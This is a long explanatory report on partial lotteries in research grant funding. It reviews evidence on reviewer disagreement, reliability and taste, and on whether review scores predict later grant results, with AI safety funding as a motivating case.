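# Partial lotteries in grantmaking and the influence of individual grantmakers

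## What a partial lottery is and where a grantmaker's preferences enter

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen or rank research grant proposals and chance decides some of the awards. It is also called a modified lottery or partial randomisation. A small number of public and private funders have used one since 2013, mostly for small grants. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) reports from interviews with funders that their strongest motive was fairness to applicants. A draw might also limit how far one decision-maker's preferences shape a field. That would matter most in a small field with few funders, such as AI safety research.

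In an invented example, a fund has money for 20 of 100 proposals. Two competent grantmakers read them all and agree that 8 are outstanding and 50 are not good enough. That leaves 42 sound proposals for 12 grants. One grantmaker prefers mathematical work by newcomers, the other prefers experiments by teams with a track record, and neither is making a mistake. If their choices among the 42 are unrelated, they will agree on about three or four of the 12 (12 × 12/42 ≈ 3.4). So eight or nine of the fund's 20 grants depend on which of them has the job. If the fund draws the 12 by lot instead, each of the 42 has a 29% chance of a grant, whoever has the job. How many proposals fall into this middle group at real funders is an empirical question.

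In this report, a grantmaker is anyone who evaluates proposals for a funder and recommends or decides grants. Large foundations call these people program officers. When a fund assigns one grantmaker to investigate an application, that person is the application's lead evaluator.

### How a grant round works

A funder opens a round with a call, an announcement of what it will pay for and who may apply. Staff screen out applications that are ineligible or off topic. Reviewers score the rest, and often a panel meets to debate and change the scores. The scores give a ranking, and the funding line is the place in the ranking where the money runs out. A board or director then gives final approval.

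The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a very large version of this. In *Research Funding*, the microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016) write that a panel of scientists reviews each application, but only two or three members read it closely. The agency converts the panel's score to a percentile and funds applications down to whatever percentile it can afford. This cutoff was above the 50th percentile when the NIH designed the system, but by 2016 it was around the 10th at some institutes. At the 10th percentile, one bad score is often enough to sink a proposal that would have survived under a looser cutoff, so each reviewer has far more power than before, though nobody decided to give it to them. Fang and Casadevall conclude that a few reviewers, who typically serve four-year terms, can steer a whole field.

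Smaller funders give more of the work to staff. *The experimental research funder's handbook*, a 2022 guide from the Research on Research Institute, describes a scheme for risky ideas at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation. Each call drew between 425 and 824 short applications. Program directors cut these to a shortlist of 100 to 130, so most applications were rejected before any outside scientist had read them. A jury of eight to ten scientists then picked out 45 to 85 sound proposals and chose 15 to 20 of them for funding, and the foundation's Secretary General approved the result.

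### Where chance can come in

In a threshold lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners from all of those. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy work this way. In a band lottery, reviewers fund the best proposals outright, reject the weakest and leave the ones in between to a draw, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does near its funding line. A funder can also hold the draw before review to select who may submit a full proposal, and reviewers then judge only those proposals.

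| Procedure | Who decides what enters the draw | What chance decides | What reviewers decide by comparing proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | Nobody (no draw) | Nothing | Every award |
| Threshold lottery | Reviewers, by pass or fail | Every award | Nothing |
| Band lottery | Reviewers, by choosing the middle group | Awards in the middle group | Outright awards and rejections |
| Draw before review | Staff, by checking eligibility | Who may submit a full proposal | Every award among those drawn |

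In the invented fund above, drawing 12 of the 42 was a band lottery. A threshold lottery would add the eight outstanding proposals to the pool, so 50 proposals would compete for 20 grants and each would have a 40% chance. On average, the fund would lose about five of the eight proposals that both grantmakers most wanted. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object to threshold lotteries because the draw can pass over a proposal and fund one that is clearly worse.

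Labels vary between authors. *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (Feliciani, Luo and Shankar, 2024) sorts selection procedures into five types, from no chance at all to pure chance. It classes the Swiss scheme as "tie-breaking", separate from schemes that always hold a draw but let the best proposals bypass it. Both count as band lotteries here, because in both the reviewers choose the top proposals themselves. The share of awards decided by chance matters more than the label, and that share varies very widely among schemes called "partial lotteries".

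A round at the University of Leeds sits near the bottom of that range. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes how pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 new applications for internal grants. Six applications got a yes on every question and won grants outright. Fourteen failed. The other six had one "no" each and went into a draw, but the remaining money covered only one of them. Five follow-up projects from the year before had also won grants without entering the draw, so chance decided one award in twelve. Chance had a much larger role at the Volkswagen Foundation, which added a draw in 2017. After the jury had made its choice, the foundation drew the same number of proposals from all the sound ones, including the jury's picks. If it drew one of those picks, it did not draw a replacement, so up to half of the awards came from the draw.

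The largest lottery before review took place at a German foundation for innovation in higher education. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, report that its 2024 call attracted 5,792 eligible expressions of interest of at most 1,500 characters each. The foundation drew 500, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. This process saves a great deal of writing, and Luebber and colleagues estimate that it costs 68% less than a single stage of full review, based partly on applicants' own reports of their hours. Reviewers still chose about a third of the full proposals, and their preferences could affect those choices as much as in an ordinary round.

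### The early proposals

People were discussing grant lotteries before the date usually given for the idea's origin. *Let's have a grant lottery*, a letter in Times Higher Education dated 13 February 1998, welcomed another reader's plan to award grants by lot. The writer recalled once suggesting that Britain's Economic and Social Research Council randomly assign proposals to peer review or a draw and compare the results, a suggestion that "met with a stunned silence".

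Two weeks later, The Lancet published *Chance and grants* (Greenberg, 1998), a one-page piece that later writers treat as the origin of the debate. Greenberg argued that chance already played a big part in who got money. Under his plan, "the system will sanctify chance as the determining factor" (quoted in Stafford, 2025, *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*). Feliciani and colleagues read this as a full lottery, with no expert panel. They know of no funder that has run one, though it still has defenders. The philosopher Shaw argues that lotteries that skip the sorting phase, or that give some applications better odds, could be fairer than the ones now in use.

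In Fang and Casadevall's 2016 scheme, reviewers first identify the applications with merit, and a computer then draws the winners at random. If there were money for 10% of applications, the top 20 to 30% would enter the draw, giving each a chance of between one in three and one in two. Losers could enter again at the next draw four months later, and no researcher could have more than one application in a draw. Fang and Casadevall justify the scheme by arguing that experts can weed out infeasible or badly conceived work but cannot reliably rank the good proposals.

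New Zealand was still the only country with such a scheme when Barnett (2016) replied to the essay in *Funding by Lottery*. He suspected that agency staff and politicians found lotteries unpalatable. But Egger, president of the research council at Switzerland's national funder, recalls in *Random selection for science funding* that when an angry applicant told him getting a grant was a lottery, he grumbled to himself that drawing lots would make life easier. After reading Fang and Casadevall, he proposed a band lottery, which would sort projects into three groups and draw lots only among the good ones that the budget could not cover. He also saw a political risk that the public might think his foundation unwilling or unable to assess applications.

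### Noise, bias and taste

Advocates of lotteries tend to conflate three complaints about reviewers: that they are erratic, that they discriminate, and that they favour their own kind of science.

Reviewer noise is variation in judgments of the same proposal caused by things unrelated to it, such as the time of day or the application's place on the list, both of which RoRI mentions. Bias against a group of applicants consistently lowers their scores because of something that should not count. One meta-analysis that Fang and Casadevall cite found women about 7% less likely than men to obtain funding. Taste is a grantmaker's stable preference for some kinds of research and researchers over others, where the stated criteria don't decide between them.

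A formula from the simulations of Feliciani and colleagues helps to keep these apart. With a subscript $j$ added for the person who judges, the score of proposal $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = \hat{x}_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij} + b_i\lambda_j$$

Here $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error, which averages out to zero. The term $b_i$ is a trait that should not matter, such as the applicant's gender, and $\lambda_j$ is how strongly that trait sways the judge. The term $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the score the judge would give with unlimited knowledge and time. Feliciani and colleagues let this ideal score differ between reviewers or panels because they doubt that anyone can assess research quality objectively. Taste is a lasting pattern in those differences, so two grantmakers who make no errors and hold no prejudices can still rank the same proposals differently.

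So fixing one may not fix another. If a grantmaker could make $n$ independent readings of a proposal, the typical error in their average would fall by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and her fondness for theory would show more clearly. Adding reviewers with different tastes would dilute any one person's preferences, but not a prejudice they all share. Hiding applicants' names helps only against bias that depends on knowing them. The Volkswagen Foundation's jury never knew who the applicants were, yet before 2017 the funded topics were less varied than the foundation had hoped. Women and young researchers who reached the shortlist won less often, which the foundation attributed to inexperience in writing proposals.

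A draw removes all three from the choice among proposals in the pool, along with whatever the reviewers knew about which of those proposals were better. It doesn't change how the proposals got into the pool.

The usual measure of agreement does not separate the three either. Inter-rater reliability describes how far reviewers of the same proposals agree, often as an intraclass correlation between 0 and 1. In a simple version,

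$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{P}}{\sigma^2_{P} + \sigma^2_{T} + \sigma^2_{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_P$ is the variance between proposals on which reviewers agree, $\sigma^2_T$ the variance from differing tastes and $\sigma^2_N$ the variance from noise. A low value can come from taste, from noise or from both, and one score per reviewer per proposal cannot settle which. A prejudice that every reviewer shares ends up in $\sigma^2_P$ and makes the panel look more reliable.

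A grantmaker's taste is not necessarily a defect. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines ARPA-E, a US agency for unconventional energy research that lets its program directors choose projects. The directors tended to fund proposals on which outside experts disagreed, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called "creative". An agency that exists to pursue novel ideas may want its directors to have these preferences. The concern is that one person's taste can have too much influence over funding for too long, with nobody in a position to notice what it leaves out.

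### Where one person's taste can act

A grantmaker's preferences first affect the choice of field and the wording of the call for applications. Under one of ARPA-E's two funding models, a single director "decides what problem to solve and why", according to the trade outlet Executive Gov, though colleagues test the idea before it goes ahead. A lottery among applications cannot affect this choice, because applicants do not submit projects that fall outside the call.

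A grantmaker also shapes the pool of applications before the deadline, by encouraging some people to apply and missing others they have never heard of. A draw late in the process can't undo this, as Luebber and colleagues point out about bias. An early draw might help a little by making applying less work. Women's share of applications to the German foundation rose from 41% to about 45% after it introduced the draw. This is weak evidence about ordinary review, because the comparison is with a single earlier round that took applications first come, first served. It also concerns gender rather than kinds of research.

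The threshold is a harder problem, because a draw can make it matter more. Davies and Ingram ask whether human bias merely moves to the setting of the threshold. One Leeds reviewer noticed that every extra application passed into the draw lowered the odds of the others. A grantmaker could exploit this by failing sound proposals she doesn't like. If there are 12 grants for 42 sound proposals, failing the half she likes least raises the odds of the rest from 29% to 57%, so her preferences influence the result without her ranking anything.

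A draw can replace some or all of the ranking, the step where a forceful panel member has the most influence. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) cites a journalist who watched an American Cancer Society panel and saw one or two reviewers change the others' preferences, a "cheerleader" effect. A threshold lottery removes the ranking entirely, while a band lottery removes only the middle of it, so reviewers' preferences can still affect which applications are funded outright. Davies and Ingram concede that at Leeds, reviewers' liking for certain topics could have helped some applications win outright awards.

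Some reformers want more individual judgment at this step. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that agencies let talented program officers make funding decisions and that they try golden tickets, which let one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Each Volkswagen juror had a similar power, a wild card for a project the jury could not agree on, and the jurors used it sparingly.

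Final approval comes after the draw, so the draw constrains it only if the funder has agreed to accept the result. Fang and Casadevall would let program officers step in afterwards to fund people who repeatedly qualify but lose, or fields that have had bad luck. At Leeds, the protocol allowed the team to repeat the draw if the winners favoured a privileged group. The team checked and found no reason to do so. Both provisions have decent reasons behind them, but they give a person the final decision. A fund that wanted the draw to bind its staff would have to write down beforehand the few grounds, such as fraud, for overturning it.

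## Repeat-review studies: how much a decision depends on the reviewer

The simplest way to measure how much a grant decision depends on the reviewer is to give the same proposals to different reviewers and count how many decisions change. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) did this with 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half of them funded and half rejected. According to the summary in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, the second review changed the decision on 25% of them. Picking half of the proposals at random would have changed about 50%, so agreement was roughly halfway between perfect and random.

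Mayo and colleagues (2006) compared two ways of reviewing 32 proposals to the research institute of the McGill University Health Center. In one, an 11-member committee judged the proposals. In the other, a committee member and a subject expert reviewed each proposal independently. The results agreed poorly. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers got it. This was a small competition at one institute, but it suggests that two reviewers are too few to ensure that even the top-ranked proposal gets funded.

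Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because two panels that reject nearly everything will agree on most proposals by chance. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The National Science Foundation result works out at $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$. In a comparison of two similar review procedures on 248 proposals, also summarised in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, kappa was only 0.29. It rose to 0.44 when the question was simply whether a proposal was clearly fundable. That is mildly encouraging for threshold lotteries, which ask reviewers to sort proposals but not to rank them.

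Reviewers agree more often at some funders. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council sent 60 applications for early-career fellowships to two separate panels, without telling the panel members which applications were duplicates. Both panels funded 23% of them and both rejected 60%, so they disagreed on only 17%. Still, on average, each panel rejected about a quarter of the applications the other funded.

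### Resampling the judges

A second review is expensive, but a computer can simulate one from the scores of a single round. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* does this for the Australian council's 2009 project grants, using scores from 45 panels of 7 to 13 members. For each proposal, the computer repeatedly drew scores at random from those the panel members had given, allowing repeats, to represent a slightly different panel. It then checked whether the proposal's new rank was above or below the funding line.

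The council had funded 620 of 2,705 proposals. Only 255 proposals (9% of the total) stayed above the line in every resample, and 1,662 always stayed below it. The remaining 788 were above the line in some resamples and below it in others. Of these, 365 had won grants in the real round, making up 59% of all awards. The invented fund described earlier was close to the Australian result, with 12 of its 20 awards (60%) going to proposals in the middle group.

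The 59% is the share of winners that fell below the funding line in at least one resample, not the chance that a winner would lose. Some of these 365 "sometimes funded" proposals may have been nearly certain of their grants, so the figure makes the system look less reliable than it was. But the method also errs in the other direction, because resampling can only reuse the opinions of people who were in the room. Those people's scores were probably not independent, since two spokespeople led the discussion of each proposal and the other members had often not read it in detail. Graves and his co-authors expected two separate panels to differ more than their resamples did.

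The panels also varied greatly in consistency. In the least consistent panel, only one proposal always won, and another ranked anywhere from fifth best to last. In the most consistent panel, every member gave the same score to a cluster of six proposals, and all six always won.

### The NeurIPS experiments

The evidence closest to AI safety research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference where many AI safety researchers publish. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. In the 2014 experiment, which Wang cites as evidence that conference scores vary substantially, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%). Beygelzimer and colleagues, who ran the 2021 experiment, found disagreement on 23% of the duplicated papers and estimated that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the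 conference repeated its review.

These rates are close to the 25% at the National Science Foundation, but they are worse news for the winners. Suppose each committee accepts a share $a$ of the papers and the two disagree on a share $d$. Half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted, so the share of its winners that the other committee would reject is

$$\frac{d}{2a}$$

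Half of the proposals in the National Science Foundation sample were funded, which gives $0.25/(2 \times 0.5) = 25\%$. The 2014 conference accepted about 22.5% of papers, which gives $0.26/(2 \times 0.225) \approx 58\%$. Nearly the same rate of disagreement affects more than twice the share of winners when the acceptance rate is lower.

A low success rate also complicates Fang and Casadevall's claim, made in defence of their lottery, that reviewers can recognise weak work even if they cannot rank the good. At the 2014 conference, a paper that one committee rejected had about an 83% chance of rejection by the other, while an accepted paper had only about a 42% chance of a second acceptance. But because most papers are rejected, two committees choosing at random would also have agreed on more of each other's rejections (77.5%) than acceptances (22.5%). A similar pattern appears in *The Influence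 of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, where pairs of reviewers agreed on the fundability of 81–82% of the poorer applications and 33–35% of the top ones. Yet their scores were further apart on the poorer applications. It was easier to agree that these should not be funded than to agree on how good they were.

Reviewers of a paper can check finished proofs and experiments, while reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the work will succeed, which should make proposals harder to agree on. But grant reviewers usually know who the applicants are and can consider their track records, which NeurIPS reviewers were not supposed to see. A large conference also has to recruit thousands of reviewers with very uneven experience, whereas a small fund can choose a few people it trusts. So agreement on AI safety grants could be higher or lower than at NeurIPS, and someone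 would have to run the experiment at a fund to find out.

### How agreement grows with the number of reviewers

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.3 means that differences between proposals account for 30% of the variance in scores. The other 70% comes from everything else, including who the reviewers were. So the scores of two randomly chosen reviewers correlate at about 0.3.

Similar values are common. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) cite single-reviewer values of 0.17 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund. They found values from 0.18 to 0.29 in their own study of 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. In *Peer review of grant applications in biology and medicine*, Reinhart (2009) found 0.41 for 496 Swiss applications, with a much higher value in biology (0.45) than in medicine (0.20).

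An average of several scores is more reliable than one score. Averaging $k$ independent reviewers leaves the variance between proposals as it is and divides the rest by $k$. If $\rho$ is the ICC for a single reviewer, the reliability of the average is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For $\rho = 0.3$ and three reviewers it gives $0.9/1.6 \approx 0.56$.

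| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability, starting from 0.3 | Winners that a second panel would also fund, starting from 0.3 | Reliability, starting from 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 41% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 47% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 55% | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 68% | 0.51 |

The third column shows what each level of reliability means for funding decisions, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution and that two independent panels of the same size each fund 20% of the proposals. Two panels choosing at random would share 20% of their winners. With one reviewer each, they would share a third. Seven reviewers reach a reliability of 0.75, a common benchmark for good reliability, but 40% of the winners still depend on which seven people the funder asked. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders would need eight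 to 14 reviewers per application to reach the same benchmark.

Few funders could afford that, but a modest increase can cost little compared with the grants themselves. In the Australian resampling study, panels of 11 were the most reliable of the sizes tested, and each additional correct decision cost about A$18,500, or 3% of an average grant. Wang cites an analysis of 1,561 reviews of 280 applications in which the average score predicted the funding board's decision far better than one reviewer's score did, though having more than four reviewers made no material difference. This is a weaker test of reliability, because the board has usually seen those reviews before deciding.

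The last column of the table starts from a much lower single-reviewer reliability. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analysed an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 proposals for R01 grants, the NIH's main project grants. About 26 people reviewed each proposal, far more than in ordinary review. The reliability of the overall score was about 0.2 with three reviewers and reached 0.5 with 12. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

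Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) got a similar result with fewer people in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers judge 25 applications and found essentially no agreement. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

Both experiments used proposals that the NIH had funded, either at once or after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains for the one by Pier and colleagues. Hopeless proposals were missing, which lowers the ICC even if reviewers are just as careful, because the proposals differ less from one another. This effect can be strong. At one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers of the same application gave closer scores on average than at the other three funders, but the ICC was the lowest of the four because the applications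 also got very similar average scores. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) describes a reanalysis that used the full range of applications from two review systems and found reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.64 for several reviewers together. Earlier studies, some of them limited to the best applications, had found 0 to 0.50.

So a value of 0.08 is too pessimistic for a whole round with many weak proposals. But the narrow range is the relevant one for a band lottery, which draws only among proposals of similar quality. Evidence from that range shows more agreement between reviewers than the NIH experiments suggest. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) reports ICCs of 0.31 to 0.50 in five fellowship panels that had already set aside the clear winners and losers. Panel members scored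 without seeing one another's scores, but they had discussed the proposals first.

### What happens when reviewers talk

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers judge independently. Most panels meet, though, and a funder might hope that members will correct one another's mistakes in discussion. If they do, two panels that discuss the same proposals should agree with each other more than their members did beforehand.

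Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) compared two panels' scores for the same 65 proposals at the Academy of Finland. According to Heyard and colleagues, agreement between the panels' scores after discussion had a kappa of 0.23. The averages of individual reviewers' scores gave the same kappa, so discussion did not make the panels' scores more consistent.

In mock NIH panels, discussion led the members of each panel to a common view, but that view differed between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels, slightly worse than chance.

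A funder that sees only one panel's final scores could easily mistake agreement for reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that agreement after discussion may come from deference to authority or from the first number someone mentions. Ten reviewers who talk before scoring may therefore count as far fewer than ten independent reviewers in the formula. Discussion can still help, since someone may point out a flaw that the others missed. Wang cites a large set of panels in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a notional funding line, more often down than up. But the Finnish and NIH results provide no evidence that such changes bring panels closer to a shared standard.

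### Leniency, taste and day-to-day variation

These studies show that decisions depend on the reviewer, but they do not yet show that reviewers' preferences steer a field. Suppose a grantmaker decides 12 close cases a year for five years. If her judgments vary only with her mood, she will sometimes favour theory and sometimes experiments, and her 60 decisions will produce a reasonable mix. If she has a lasting preference for experiments, all 60 will lean that way. Applicants may find both unfair, but only the lasting preference changes what the field works on.

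To separate these cases, the score that reviewer $j$ gives proposal $i$ on occasion $t$ can be written as

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + p_i + \ell_j + \tau_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score and $p_i$ is how far reviewers in general place proposal $i$ above or below it. The term $\ell_j$ is reviewer $j$'s leniency, which raises or lowers all her scores equally, $\tau_{ij}$ is her stable reaction to proposal $i$ in particular, and $e_{ijt}$ is what changes from day to day. Hesselberg and colleagues call the last three level, pattern and occasion noise, following Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*. Taste is the part of $\tau_{ij}$ that recurs across proposals of the same kind.

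Leniency is the easiest to deal with. If every reviewer scores every proposal, a harsh reviewer lowers all the scores equally and the ranking stays the same. But when reviewers score different proposals, applicants who get a harsh reviewer are at a disadvantage. A funder can correct for this if each reviewer scores enough proposals, as the Swiss ranking model does.

In the Norwegian data, average disagreement fell by only about 1.5% when Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the scores for each reviewer's general leniency or harshness. Leniency can have a larger effect on funding decisions than on disagreement, because a small shift in scores can reverse many decisions where few people read each application and the cutoff is tight. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites an older statistical model of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias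 influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions. That model also corrected for uncertainty in the scores, so leniency was not responsible for the whole effect.

Most of the disagreement between reviewers remains after adjusting for how lenient each one is. In the experiment that Forscher and colleagues analysed, differences between proposals accounted for very little of the variance in scores, stable differences between reviewers' averages accounted for somewhat more, and the remainder was by far the largest part. Nobody scored the same proposal twice, so this remainder combines reviewers' tastes with day-to-day variation. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS programme, attributed about half of the variation in that year's scores to reviewers' subjective opinions. Each reviewer scored a paper only once there too, so they could not tell how stable those opinions were.

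Separating them requires the same person to judge the same proposal again after a delay. Schmaling and Gallo found no earlier reports of such a test for grant reviewers. They had 605 experienced reviewers score short mock summaries of NIH-style reviews, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. The second time, the scale showed words such as "exceptional" but no numbers, to make it harder to repeat an answer from memory.

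All 83 reviewers had scored one particular summary, and the ICC between their first and second overall scores for it was 0.61. Because they all scored the same summary, differences between proposals can't have contributed to this figure, so about 61% of the disagreement between reviewers was stable over two weeks. If this held for ordinary proposals with a single-reviewer ICC of 0.3, stable differences between reviewers would account for $0.61 \times 0.7 \approx 43\%$ of all variance in scores, compared with 30% for differences between proposals.

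That calculation is only an illustration. The summary described an outstanding project with no weaknesses, so reviewers mostly differed over whether to give top marks, which may reflect leniency more than taste. Each of the 83 reviewers also rescored one of three types of summary that mentioned some risk, with 26 to 30 people per type. The values for the overall score were 0.00, 0.53 and 0.62, too scattered to support an estimate. A page of someone else's conclusions also gives reviewers less opportunity to apply their own scientific preferences than a full proposal would.

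| Study | Can it isolate leniency? | Can it separate taste from day-to-day variation? |
|---|---|---|
| Cole, Cole and Simon; Mayo and colleagues; Fogelholm and colleagues | No | No |
| Australian resampling | No | No |
| Forscher and colleagues; Hesselberg and colleagues; NeurIPS 2014 | Yes | No |
| Schmaling and Gallo | Not in the repeat scores | Only together with leniency |

One of the investigators in the NIH experiment with 43 reviewers was surprised that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed from each other in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score (quoted in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). This stable difference between reviewers looks more like a difference in strictness than a preference for certain kinds of research. Better definitions of the scores might reduce it.

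None of these studies measures taste on its own. To do that, an experiment could have the same reviewers score several proposals of each kind, such as theoretical and experimental, and score them all again some months later. A lenient or harsh reviewer would give higher or lower scores to both kinds. Day-to-day variation would appear as changes between the two rounds. A reviewer would show a taste for theory if she rated theoretical proposals higher than her colleagues did in both rounds, and did so again with new ones.

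### Whether the disagreement is expertise

A defender of peer review could accept these numbers but argue that they don't reveal a problem, because panels bring together people who know different things. A statistician may mark down a proposal for a flaw that a biologist would miss, while the biologist sees an opportunity in it that the statistician does not. If their scores differ for this reason, the average contains more information than either score alone, and a funder that replaced it with a lottery would lose that information.

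Sandström and Thelwall (2026) argue in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that low agreement does not mainly come from incompetence. Reviewers give different weights to originality, feasibility and track record even under shared guidelines, so their differences are often systematic. But two reviewers can know the same facts about a proposal and still disagree over whether a bold idea makes up for a thin track record. That disagreement is a matter of taste rather than knowledge if the funder's criteria don't settle it.

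In the available studies, specialists in a proposal's field agree less with each other than generalists do, which suggests that gaps in knowledge don't cause most of the disagreement. In Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their subject expertise to disagree less, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers with more expertise also agreed slightly less than pairs with less. Knowing more may give reviewers more to disagree about. Neither result is decisive, because funders may send their most difficult applications to specialists, and two specialists in one field can still know different parts of it.

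Forscher and colleagues estimate that a funder would need 17 to 21 reviewers to score a proposal's significance with a reliability of 0.5, more than for the overall score. Whether a question is worth answering depends at least partly on what a reviewer values. Reviewers agreed most on the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they could count publications and earlier grants. Treating agreement as the goal is therefore risky, since a panel could become very consistent by rewarding whoever already has the most money.

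A better test would pair some reviewers with a colleague from the same specialty and others with someone from a different one, and have them all score the same proposals independently. Each reviewer would then read their partner's written reasons, without scores or names, and score again in private. If the disagreement came from missing information, the pairs from different specialties should start further apart and move closer together after reading each other's reasons. Disagreement that persisted, and that showed the same pattern on the next set of proposals, would be much harder to attribute to differences in expertise.

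## Outcome studies: whether scores and individual judgment predict results

A fund that draws lots among sound proposals ignores its reviewers' opinions about which of them are better. How much it loses by doing so depends on whether those opinions predict results. Low agreement between reviewers limits how well their scores can predict, but the scores could still predict well. If the differences between reviewers are all error, an average score with reliability $R$ cannot have a correlation above $\sqrt{R}$ with any outcome. An average of three reviewers' scores with a reliability of 0.56 could therefore still reach about 0.75, which would be an excellent forecast. But reviewers could also agree on something that has no bearing on how research turns out, so testing their predictions requires following the projects and comparing their results with the scores.

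### Two readings of the same NIH grants

Li and Agha (2015) compared percentile scores with later results for 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, and the citations those papers had received by 2013. Grants whose percentile was one standard deviation (about ten points) higher, which means a worse score, received 19% fewer citations.

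This gap could arise simply because reviewers give good scores to well-known scientists, whose papers attract citations anyway. To check, Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, experience and institution. A smaller gap of 15% remained, so the reviewers had apparently noticed something that the applicants' records did not show. Their scores best predicted rare successes. After the same adjustments, a percentile score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%.

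Fang, Bowen and Casadevall objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, they reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better. Within that group, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% led to no citations. If the NIH had funded only half of the group, chosen by percentile, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% under a lottery.

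They also report the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure in these studies. The curve shows, for every possible cutoff, what share of the successes and what share of the failures would pass. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, and call their percentiles $s_1$ and $s_0$. Then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_1 < s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

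This is the probability that the more-cited grant had the better score, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall found 0.54. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) reports 0.52 for 6,873 grants from the NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). It counted a grant as successful if it produced a paper among the 10% most cited of its kind.

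These results are compatible with Li and Agha's. In the reanalysis, a grant with 130 citations and one with 5,000 count as equal successes, because both are above the median of 128. Li and Agha's averages depend heavily on the few grants with thousands of citations. The median grant in their data had 116 citations, but the mean was 291. When outcomes are this uneven, choosing grants by score can raise the total citations from a thousand grants even if scores are nearly useless for predicting how any one grant will do.

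Suppose a funder can afford half of the grants in the top 20 percentiles. Choosing them by score instead of by lot improves the average percentile by about five points. In the reanalysis, a percentile one point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations, so the gain is roughly 48 citations per grant, or a sixth of the 291 that the average grant in Li and Agha's data received. Their comparison within committees and years gives a gain closer to 10%. The lower figure is safer because the reanalysis did not adjust for the year of the award. Recent grants tended to have better percentiles, and they also benefited from a general rise in citations per paper.

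Larger budgets may also explain some of the gain. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, grants with better percentiles produced a greater number of highly cited papers but also had larger budgets, and the number of such papers per million dollars did not depend on the percentile. Output per dollar is arguably the better measure for a funder with a fixed budget. But if large grants generally produce less per dollar than small ones, dividing by cost could hide a real difference in quality.

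### Why funded grants cannot settle the matter

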